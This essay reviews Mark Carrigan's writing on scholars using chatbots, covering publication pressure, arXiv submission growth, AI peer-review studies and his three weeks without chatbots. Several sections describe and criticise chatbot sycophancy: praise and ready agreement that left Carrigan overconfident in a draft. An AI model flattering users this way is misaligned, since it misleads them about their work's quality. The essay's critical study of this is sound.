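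He had been saying for a year that universities should help students understand what it feels like to be learning. He still thought so, but now called this understanding a precarious achievement. He also saw that unreliable self-reports would be a huge problem for any system that asks students to declare how they used AI. The generative statements he has proposed for scholars have the same problem, since even an honest author can disclose only what they noticed. Unreliable self-reporting also weakens his own testimony that dialogue improves his work.

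Contractor and Reyes found that students judged AI's effect on them more accurately. Those who had used AI estimated its average effect on their scores fairly well, and the groups that gained most also thought they had gained most. This is compatible with Walton and colleagues' findings, because a group's average estimate can be right while many of its members misjudge their own cases. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning, most students mentioned both a benefit and a harm, and said that the effect depends on how people use it. Yet about a third of the AI users had it do the work for them, so explaining the distinction to people who already understand it is unlikely to change much.

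### Why output keeps rising

Even a scholar with excellent judgement needs time to use it. Writing for Social Science Space in February 2025, Carrigan explained why he doubted that dialogue would become mainstream. Universities treat productivity as a measure of an academic's worth, so people under pressure publish more. Colleagues and appointment panels come to see the higher rate as normal. Those who have kept to the old rate then look slow and have to produce more too, so the rate can rise without anyone wanting it to.

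When Carrigan began his PhD in 2008, a training session advised students not to publish while writing their theses. Fifteen years later, he found it hard to imagine a panel shortlisting anyone without at least a few publications, even for a short postdoctoral post. Most of that change happened before ChatGPT, so the pressure to publish doesn't depend on AI. But chatbots let scholars respond to it faster, and the fastest way is to have the chatbot write the text. Discussing an idea with a chatbot takes time and may lead the scholar to abandon the article. Carrigan himself was tempted to outsource his writing when a deadline was close.

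He expected some academics to be worse affected than others. Early-career academics would have to compete with colleagues who used AI to publish more. It takes time to develop a routine with these tools, and people with caring duties, paid work outside the university or chronic illness have less of it. He pointed to the pandemic, when women submitted proportionally fewer papers than men. This part of the forecast could be wrong, since a chatbot might help a parent who has only an hour to write. But if everyone's output rises, that parent may still fall behind despite saving time on each article.

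The software adds to the pressure. Carrigan has in mind built-in automation, chatbots that need less explanation, and wearable AI, which blurs the boundary between people and technology. Shen and Tamkin give a reason to worry about the reduced need for explanation. Some of their participants spent several minutes writing one question, rereading the instructions and rewording it, and the researchers think this effort may have helped them learn. They expect greater losses with tools that don't require users to write a question. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also reports that people used AI more when access cost less, and that those who asked for it did worse once it was gone.

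Researchers are using these tools more. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI in their work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, while only 27% thought they had adequate training. They also argue that publish-or-perish incentives make AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour or understanding.

The clearest figures on output come from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without journal review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took about eight years to double, then about two to double again. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, a stopgap while it works out what good practice should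 be and improves its moderation.

The kinds of paper arXiv complained about resemble those Carrigan had forecast in his book. 闻乐 (2026), reporting for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, mentions thin papers of narrow scope and "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research into several submissions.

The cap has done little so far to reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that they reached about 42,000 in October. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to whoever submits a paper, so large teams can take turns. The limit is also generous, since two papers a month make 24 a year, more than the twenty Carrigan used as an example of extreme productivity.

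More papers don't necessarily mean more outsourced thinking, however. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, argues that research which goes from question to result in days is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. Carrigan says much the same about who defines a scholarly task. Avasthi says she ranted to Claude, had it organise her points into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft. Her method combines dialogue with delegated writing, and we can't tell it from careless automation by counting submissions. arXiv's figures come largely from the sciences, so although they are consistent with the pressure Carrigan describes, they don't show what is happening in sociology or history.

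### What academic norms can do

Carrigan hoped that academics would set norms themselves. In December 2024 he told *Inside Higher Ed* that without clear norms the sector risked "sleepwalking" into a division, with human scholarship surviving mainly at elite institutions while financial pressure pushed the others to automate. He reposted these comments as *Interview with Inside Higher Education about AI text books*.

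Tom Redshaw's review of the book is sympathetic to this hope. He connects the idea of the chatbot as interlocutor with a long sociological tradition of studying how societies shape technologies. On this view, scholars who talk openly about how they use chatbots help to settle what the tools are for. Redshaw also notes that Carrigan concedes that wider social and economic forces are driving adoption. When Carrigan posted the review in January 2026, he wrote that scholarly reflexivity is not sufficient to solve these problems, "to put it mildly", but that he still believes it is necessary.

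Some evidence suggests that guidance helps. In college writing classes that allowed AI and taught students how to use it, most used it for brainstorming and research and did not have it write whole essays, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint*. Rules without supervision did much worse in Shen and Tamkin's early trials. In the first, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. These were paid online workers with little stake in learning Trio, so scholars would probably be less likely to break a rule they believed in.

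Incentives may matter more than rules. Dickinson and Marshall conclude in *Trained to stop learning*, based on research on UK students, that assessment design, not university AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or merely to produce work. For academics, the equivalent of assessment is appointment and promotion. A norm against outsourcing will be weak if panels still count articles, and a junior scholar who follows it when others don't may miss out on a job. Senior academics on these panels can change this at less risk to themselves by reading a few of each candidate's papers and asking about them.

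Scholars would first have to agree on what the norm is. Among the five in *Times Higher Education*, the molecular scientist Lynn Kamerlin uses AI to search the literature but not to help her write. Joe Moran, a professor of English, has no wish to use it at all. Moriarty says Claude wrote more than half of his contribution. Each seems able to keep to a chosen limit, but the limits differ, and all five hold established posts.

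### A direct test

The experiments with programmers and students show that people can learn less about something new when they delegate, but not whether delegation makes a scholar's argument worse. A quiz has correct answers, and an essay on carbon capture can draw on an introductory reading, but a research article has to contribute something its author could not have looked up. Both experiments also used GPT-4o, a model far behind today's. A current chatbot would probably explain things more reliably, but people would also be more tempted to let it do the work.

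To test Carrigan's claim, researchers would have to assign scholars a way of working instead of letting them choose. They could ask doctoral students and experienced academics to develop an article from their own unpublished material. One group would work without AI, another would discuss the argument with a chatbot that refused to draft prose, and a third would start from a generated draft. Specialists who didn't know which group each author was in would judge the articles and, a few weeks later, question the authors about their arguments without AI present.

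Researchers could use a chatbot that refuses to draft to study what dialogue does, but not whether people can keep to it. For that, they would need another group with an ordinary chatbot and an instruction to use it only for discussion, with half the group on a tight deadline. They could then check the logs to see how many people began asking for text, and whether the deadline or their level of experience made the difference. Stürmer's question would take longer to answer, because researchers would need to follow students who have had chatbots since school through a doctorate to see whether they learn to tell when they are thinking with a chatbot and when they are letting it think for them.

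## Whether a chatbot can challenge its user, and what reliance costs

A scholar who writes all of a book's text can still rely on a chatbot for confidence in its quality. Carrigan noticed this with the first book he wrote in dialogue with chatbots, which no other person read until relatively late. In *Will Claude tell you if your writing is crap?*, a post from March 2025, he recalls sending the book to an editor and realising that part of his confidence came from the endorsements of Claude and ChatGPT.

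Carrigan understood the appeal of having a chatbot as a reader. After one passive-aggressive peer review, he gave up writing journal articles for a long time, and years later he was still looking up the web pages of the editor and the suspected reviewer. A writer can try things out with a chatbot without facing that sort of judgement.

### Praise and agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or praise them beyond what the work deserves. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. Carrigan describes a mild form of it. The comments he asked for were specific and reliably improved the text, but they were also encouraging, because chatbots avoid negative judgements and stay polite. A writer who receives a hundred sound, cheerful suggestions will easily conclude that the book is worth improving, even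 if none of the suggestions calls it good. Carrigan thinks this encouragement is partly why he finished the first draft so quickly.

Carrigan knew that developers were trying to make chatbots less inclined to agree with users, but argued that they couldn't remove the tendency without making chatbots useless for the tasks people want them for. Even harsh criticism comes only because the user asked for it. "AI will always be with you rather than against you," he wrote. This conflates helping with agreeing. A good editor is also on the author's side, and may help by advising them to drop the book. A firmer difference between an editor and a chatbot is that the editor can turn the book down, whereas a writer who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask again.

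When Carrigan put his worry to Claude 3.5, it agreed with him. It added that chatbots amplify a user's thinking and are not "true interlocutors", which is what he hopes they can be. He wondered whether Claude had understood the point or was demonstrating the fault, then set the question aside because Claude doesn't "see" anything. But if Claude would have agreed just as readily with the opposite claim, its agreement gave him no reason to believe either claim. He could have tested this by arguing in a new conversation that chatbots make excellent critics.

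He had taken a gentler view in June 2024. In *How to enjoy writing #22*, he compares an LLM to a prism that refracts a user's writing through a condensation of human culture, and then to a "computational mirror" in which users dance with their own intellect. The two images differ because a mirror reflects only what is in front of it, while the culture condensed in an LLM includes many objections that its user has never met. Claude raised none of these objections in the post, and each of its four replies begins by approving of something Carrigan had just written.

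Carrigan describes the problem better in *On warming to a theme* (March 2026). People in a good meeting gradually warm to an idea and begin to build on it, whereas LLMs do so immediately with any idea, even if it's "a crap one". In a meeting some suggestions are ignored, and whoever made them has to work out whether they were bad or whether colleagues missed the point. Carrigan suspects that people who develop their ideas with LLMs from the start won't acquire this discernment. Stürmer has a similar fear about the ability to tell thinking from its substitute. Carrigan has since called language models "compulsive meaning makers" in the title of a post. He believes someone whose ideas are usually good can safely enjoy LLMs' enthusiasm, but in 2025 he had asked how many of us can be sure our ideas are usually good.

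### An objection that changed a book

By April 2026, Carrigan was asking Claude to challenge him. In *If you want LLMs to push you intellectually*, he shares a custom instruction, which Claude takes into account in every conversation. In it, he tells Claude to lead with the strongest objection, defend whichever position is actually stronger, and not flatter him. He says it really works, but he had to tone down the first version because about a fifth of the time the critique was so devastating that it undercut his efforts to develop the idea.

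A user can make a chatbot much less agreeable, but the user also decides how harsh its criticism may be. Carrigan may well have been right to soften the instruction, since a new idea sometimes needs protection from harsh criticism. But a writer protecting a hopeless idea would make the same change and believe it was justified for the same reason.

Carrigan reports in *AI labs are driving anthropomorphic reactions* that Claude Opus 4.7 argued a position more readily than its predecessors and resisted conversations in which a user seemed attached to it. The model's most consequential objection was about enshittification, the decline of a digital service as its owner extracts more money from users who have come to depend on it.

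Carrigan had been predicting this for chatbots. He argues that AI companies sell them below cost and investors cover the difference. Once the companies go public, or the bubble bursts, investors will stop paying, and the companies will raise prices and design chatbots to keep users attached. Companies may therefore come to exploit people through the same chatbots that help them think today.

Opus 4.7 objected that nothing could count against this argument. If a chatbot behaved badly, Carrigan could say it was already enshittified, and if it behaved well, he could say the decline hadn't reached it yet. Opus also pointed out that he asserted the prediction more than he argued for it. He relied on a comparison with social media, although he said in his eighth chapter that the economics were different.

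In *Preparing oneself for a future of enshittified chatbots*, on 3 May, Carrigan accepted Opus's objection that he couldn't define enshittification by anything observable in a model. "Opus is just straightforwardly right here," he wrote, and he admitted that he might therefore fail to recognise enshittification as a user. He took the objection to his human co-author, who was already slightly sceptical of the weight Carrigan gave the concept. They kept enshittification as one part of the process but stopped resting the whole analysis on it.

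Claude's objection is Carrigan's best evidence that a chatbot can challenge its user. Anyone can assess it without trusting Claude, and it went against a view he had defended at length. He says it came outside his usual request for strong criticism, though he had the custom instruction in place by mid-April. His co-author already had doubts, so it is less clear that he needed a chatbot to hear the objection. Carrigan's own explanation is that Opus loosened his "aesthetic attachment" to the concept, after which he and his co-author could do the conceptual work.

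### How good the criticism is

One scholar's successes can't show how good such criticism usually is. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, assessed it on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three models, with access to any code and supplementary files, reviewed the same manuscripts that the journals' own reviewers had seen. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

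| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer, and the other two models were statistically tied with that reviewer. No human had raised about a quarter of the models' criticisms. But all three models were wrong more often than the best human, and many of their mistakes came from being too severe. The scientists complained most often that a model had treated a field's normal practice as a defect. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. The scientists also often complained that a model's demands were too harsh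 or went beyond the paper's scope. Claude criticised an air pollution study for ignoring a known bias, although the study included an equation to deal with it.

Overly harsh reviews are consistent with the trouble Carrigan had with his first custom instruction. A model that responds enthusiastically to any theme in conversation can be too severe when asked for faults. But even an excellent list of faults doesn't tell a writer whether the book is worth finishing, and Claude and ChatGPT had made Carrigan overconfident about that.

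The result may also apply less well to his field. A model can check a statistical method or read submitted code, which human reviewers seldom have time for, but a sociological argument has less that can be checked this way. Even in the sciences, two experts rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether a model sticks to a sound objection when the author argues back, which matters more in the long conversations that Carrigan recommends. He calls Opus 4.7 a big improvement at intellectual pushback, but on an automated version of their test it scored 50.5 out of 100 and the older Opus 4.5 scored 50.9, so he may have been responding partly to its manner.

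Researchers seem to welcome such reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and a survey of authors, reviewers and committee members that drew 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. They gave their impressions, though, whereas Kim and colleagues had experts check each criticism.

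Kim and colleagues' least encouraging finding for Carrigan is that two models' criticisms of a paper overlap more than two human reviewers' do. When they compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two different models made the same point, compared with 3% from two human reviewers. A writer who takes a draft from Claude to ChatGPT will therefore get a less independent second opinion than one who asks a second colleague.

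### Claude and Codex as rivals

Carrigan was already trying something like this in public. His blog was in its sixteenth year and approaching 7,000 posts, and he wanted help with the ideas he had left undeveloped there. *Using LLMs to support blogging as knowledge infrastructure* describes how he set this up. Each month Claude Cowork, a version of Claude that can operate a web browser, read all his posts and published a review meant to push back on his assumptions. Codex, an OpenAI system, wrote another review, which Carrigan prompted it to write as Claude's rival, looking for insights Claude had missed. Claude then opened ChatGPT in his browser and debated with it what Carrigan should work on next.

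In *What Should Mark Do in March?* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude mostly agreed with each other. ChatGPT warned that an account of one man's chatbot use might be methodologically thin, but accepted Claude's reply that a systematic description could serve as a case study. They settled on four pieces for Carrigan to write. In *Claude's Roundup of Mark's March Blogging* (2026), Claude noted that he had written none of them in the form they proposed, and asked whether the dialogues had merely produced "a consensus that flatters your existing direction".

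ChatGPT and Claude differed more in *What Should Mark Do in April?* (2026). ChatGPT argued that Carrigan should complete a rough draft of his book. Claude argued that he should work out criteria for distinguishing good uses of chatbots from bad ones. ChatGPT made the strong objection that universities would turn these criteria into the "responsible use" checklists he was trying to resist. But the debate ended with the two proposals merged into one long essay. In its write-up, Claude said the two models "meant nearly the same thing from different directions".

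On the same day, 31 March, Carrigan published *Claude's Quarterly Review* (2026), for which he had asked Claude to evaluate the first three months. Opus 4.6 later persuaded him that the debate prompt wasn't working, and wrote a replacement. The new prompt still called for a critical exchange, but instead of asking what he should do next, it focused on elaborating "what's already in motion". The models were probably better suited to this, since he had made little use of their plans. The change also brought the exercise closer to the prism of 2024.

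The reviews challenged him most effectively over money. In March, Claude pointed out that his practice depended on subsidised prices, which by his own analysis wouldn't last, and that he hadn't faced this. The models became more insistent each month, whereas a colleague might have raised the matter once and then politely let it drop. In the May post he conceded that he had been avoiding the question and gave a partial answer. He would probably pay about £250 a month to keep Claude Opus. If the company limited his use even at that price, he would save it for what mattered most. He would rather leave than stay with an increasingly manipulative service.

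Carrigan wrote that the experiment was increasing his output and that he felt he was doing the best intellectual work of his life, but he added that he might be caught in a feedback loop. He had felt confident about the earlier book too. This time he had a co-author outside the loop, which is a safeguard. The rise in output is weaker evidence. In April 2025, in a passage that Velcro City quotes, he had resolved to do one thing at a time and put quality first because he could now produce so much. A year later he cited two books in twelve months as a reason not to worry.

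### Three weeks without a chatbot

In June, according to *Claude's Roundup of Mark's June Blogging*, Carrigan wrote that he had spent more than £100 in five days on Claude Fable, a newer model, and that his whole style of use wasn't sustainable. In July he deleted his ChatGPT and Claude accounts. He was practising for a future in which chatbots are more expensive and less reliable, and wanted to find out where they helped him and where he used them out of habit.

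Much of what Carrigan reported in *One week after deleting my LLM accounts* was minor. He wondered about the economics of escape rooms, which would once have led to a half-hour conversation, and let the subject drop. He started chatting with Google Search before remembering that he was meant to be abstaining. He didn't reorganise his blog as planned, because he could no longer imagine doing such tedious work by hand. He felt less distracted, but thought this was more likely because he was on leave and away from email.

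Two of his observations were more serious. When a health and fitness question came up, he realised that he already knew enough to answer it and had been going to a chatbot for confidence. He also felt a strong urge to show the post to a chatbot while writing it. He had got into the habit of sharing nearly everything he wrote with Claude Opus, mainly because its responses always gave him more to think about. He felt slightly exposed without its light copy-editing. He couldn't tell from a week's holiday what he would miss in his scholarly work, but he did notice again that he was relying on a chatbot for confidence, which had worried him in 2025.

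Carrigan had hoped to stay away from chatbots until going without them was obviously harming him, and at least until August. He went three weeks without one. According to Claude's closing review, he opened new accounts in August, which suggests he came back near the earliest date he had set.

In *Why is it a bad thing to be dependent on LLMs?*, Carrigan asks why this dependence troubles him when he is content to depend on his glasses and Google Maps. Two of his five reasons concern skills that people never develop or gradually lose. Another two are that subscribing to a large technology company is uncomfortable in itself, and that the company could raise its prices or make the product worse. The last is that a user no longer has to look for people to talk to. He connects this with "communicative reflexivity", Archer's term for working out what to do by talking it over with others. He argues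 that chatbots can benefit someone now even though many of the harms will come later.

The loss of human company is the least speculative of the five losses in Carrigan's own case, because no other person read his first book for most of the time he was writing it. It would also be the hardest loss to repair by paying more. His co-author could test the objection to enshittification because they were already working together.

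### Relief and effort

Carrigan had long assumed that putting an experience into words enriches it, but he has doubts in *Does articulation blunt inner experience or elaborate it?* (August 2026). The previous year he had begun taking breaks of two weeks to two months from blogging when something major was happening in his life. He found that frequent posting made him less willing to stay with a difficult experience, even when he was posting about something else. He concluded that the effect of articulation depends on its psychological context, and that some meanings need time before anyone tries to name them.

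He showed the post to Claude Opus 5 along with the draft of a book on psychoanalysis and LLMs that he is writing with Stürmer. Opus replied that the problem was how often he wrote. Seven thousand posts in sixteen years is about one every twenty hours, so he left hardly anything unformulated for long. Opus then drew an answer to his question from a passage quoted in the manuscript, which says that people can either think their way through frustration or get rid of it. On this answer, articulation deepens an experience when the writer stays with something hard to put into words, and discharges it when writing is a way to avoid staying with it.

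Opus derived a test from this. Writers who feel better after finishing a post should be suspicious of it, because discharge feels like relief, whereas elaboration feels like effort and often leaves the matter "more vivid and less settled".

The test would be a useful check on someone who writes as fluently as Carrigan, and it could show when a writer is merely comforted by a chatbot's praise. As a general rule, it is too severe. A scholar who finally finds the flaw in an argument feels deserved relief, while hours of effort can come from simple confusion. The test also depends on people judging their own state correctly, and the evidence on students' judgements of their learning gives little reason to expect that they will. A chatbot told to raise objections could unsettle a writer with a bad objection as easily as with a good one.

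Opus had told Carrigan that the answer was in his own manuscript. He agreed about the distinction between deepening and discharging, saying he had been 90% of the way there. But he thought the test, which he judged "extremely good", was not latent in his text, and he saw a risk that Claude's articulation was replacing his own.

Carrigan had already rejected the mirror view in *Tfw the LLM which autonomously reads your blog accuses you*, from March. Opus 4.6 had accused him of being enchanted by LLMs, and GPT-5.2 explained that the accusation only brought out tensions already present in his writing. He replied that GPT-5.2 had contributed something of its own and was hiding it. He called the result a peculiar kind of "co-production". There is also reason to be wary when a chatbot offers the mirror view, because users are pleased to hear that a good idea was theirs all along.

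Within days of the August post, Claude wrongly credited the test to Carrigan, calling it his own criterion in *Claude's final round up of my blogging*. Carrigan had said that the test wasn't latent in his text, but Claude reported him as saying this about the link to his manuscript. If a model can confuse the two contributions with the post in front of it, a scholar working from memory months later will find it even harder to credit them correctly.

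Claude applied the test to its own reviews. It judged the January review mostly relief and some later ones closer to elaboration, and argued that any monthly review tends towards relief because it gives the month a tidy shape whether or not the thinking is finished. It said it couldn't tell which its final review was, because it had no feeling of relief or effort to go by. ChatGPT had already written a closing entry, and Claude reported that the two had read the blog differently but reached the same conclusions about the series as a whole. Carrigan ended the series on 14 August. In his one-sentence introduction to *ChatGPT's final round up of my blogging* (2026), he said he wanted to give the models "a final say".
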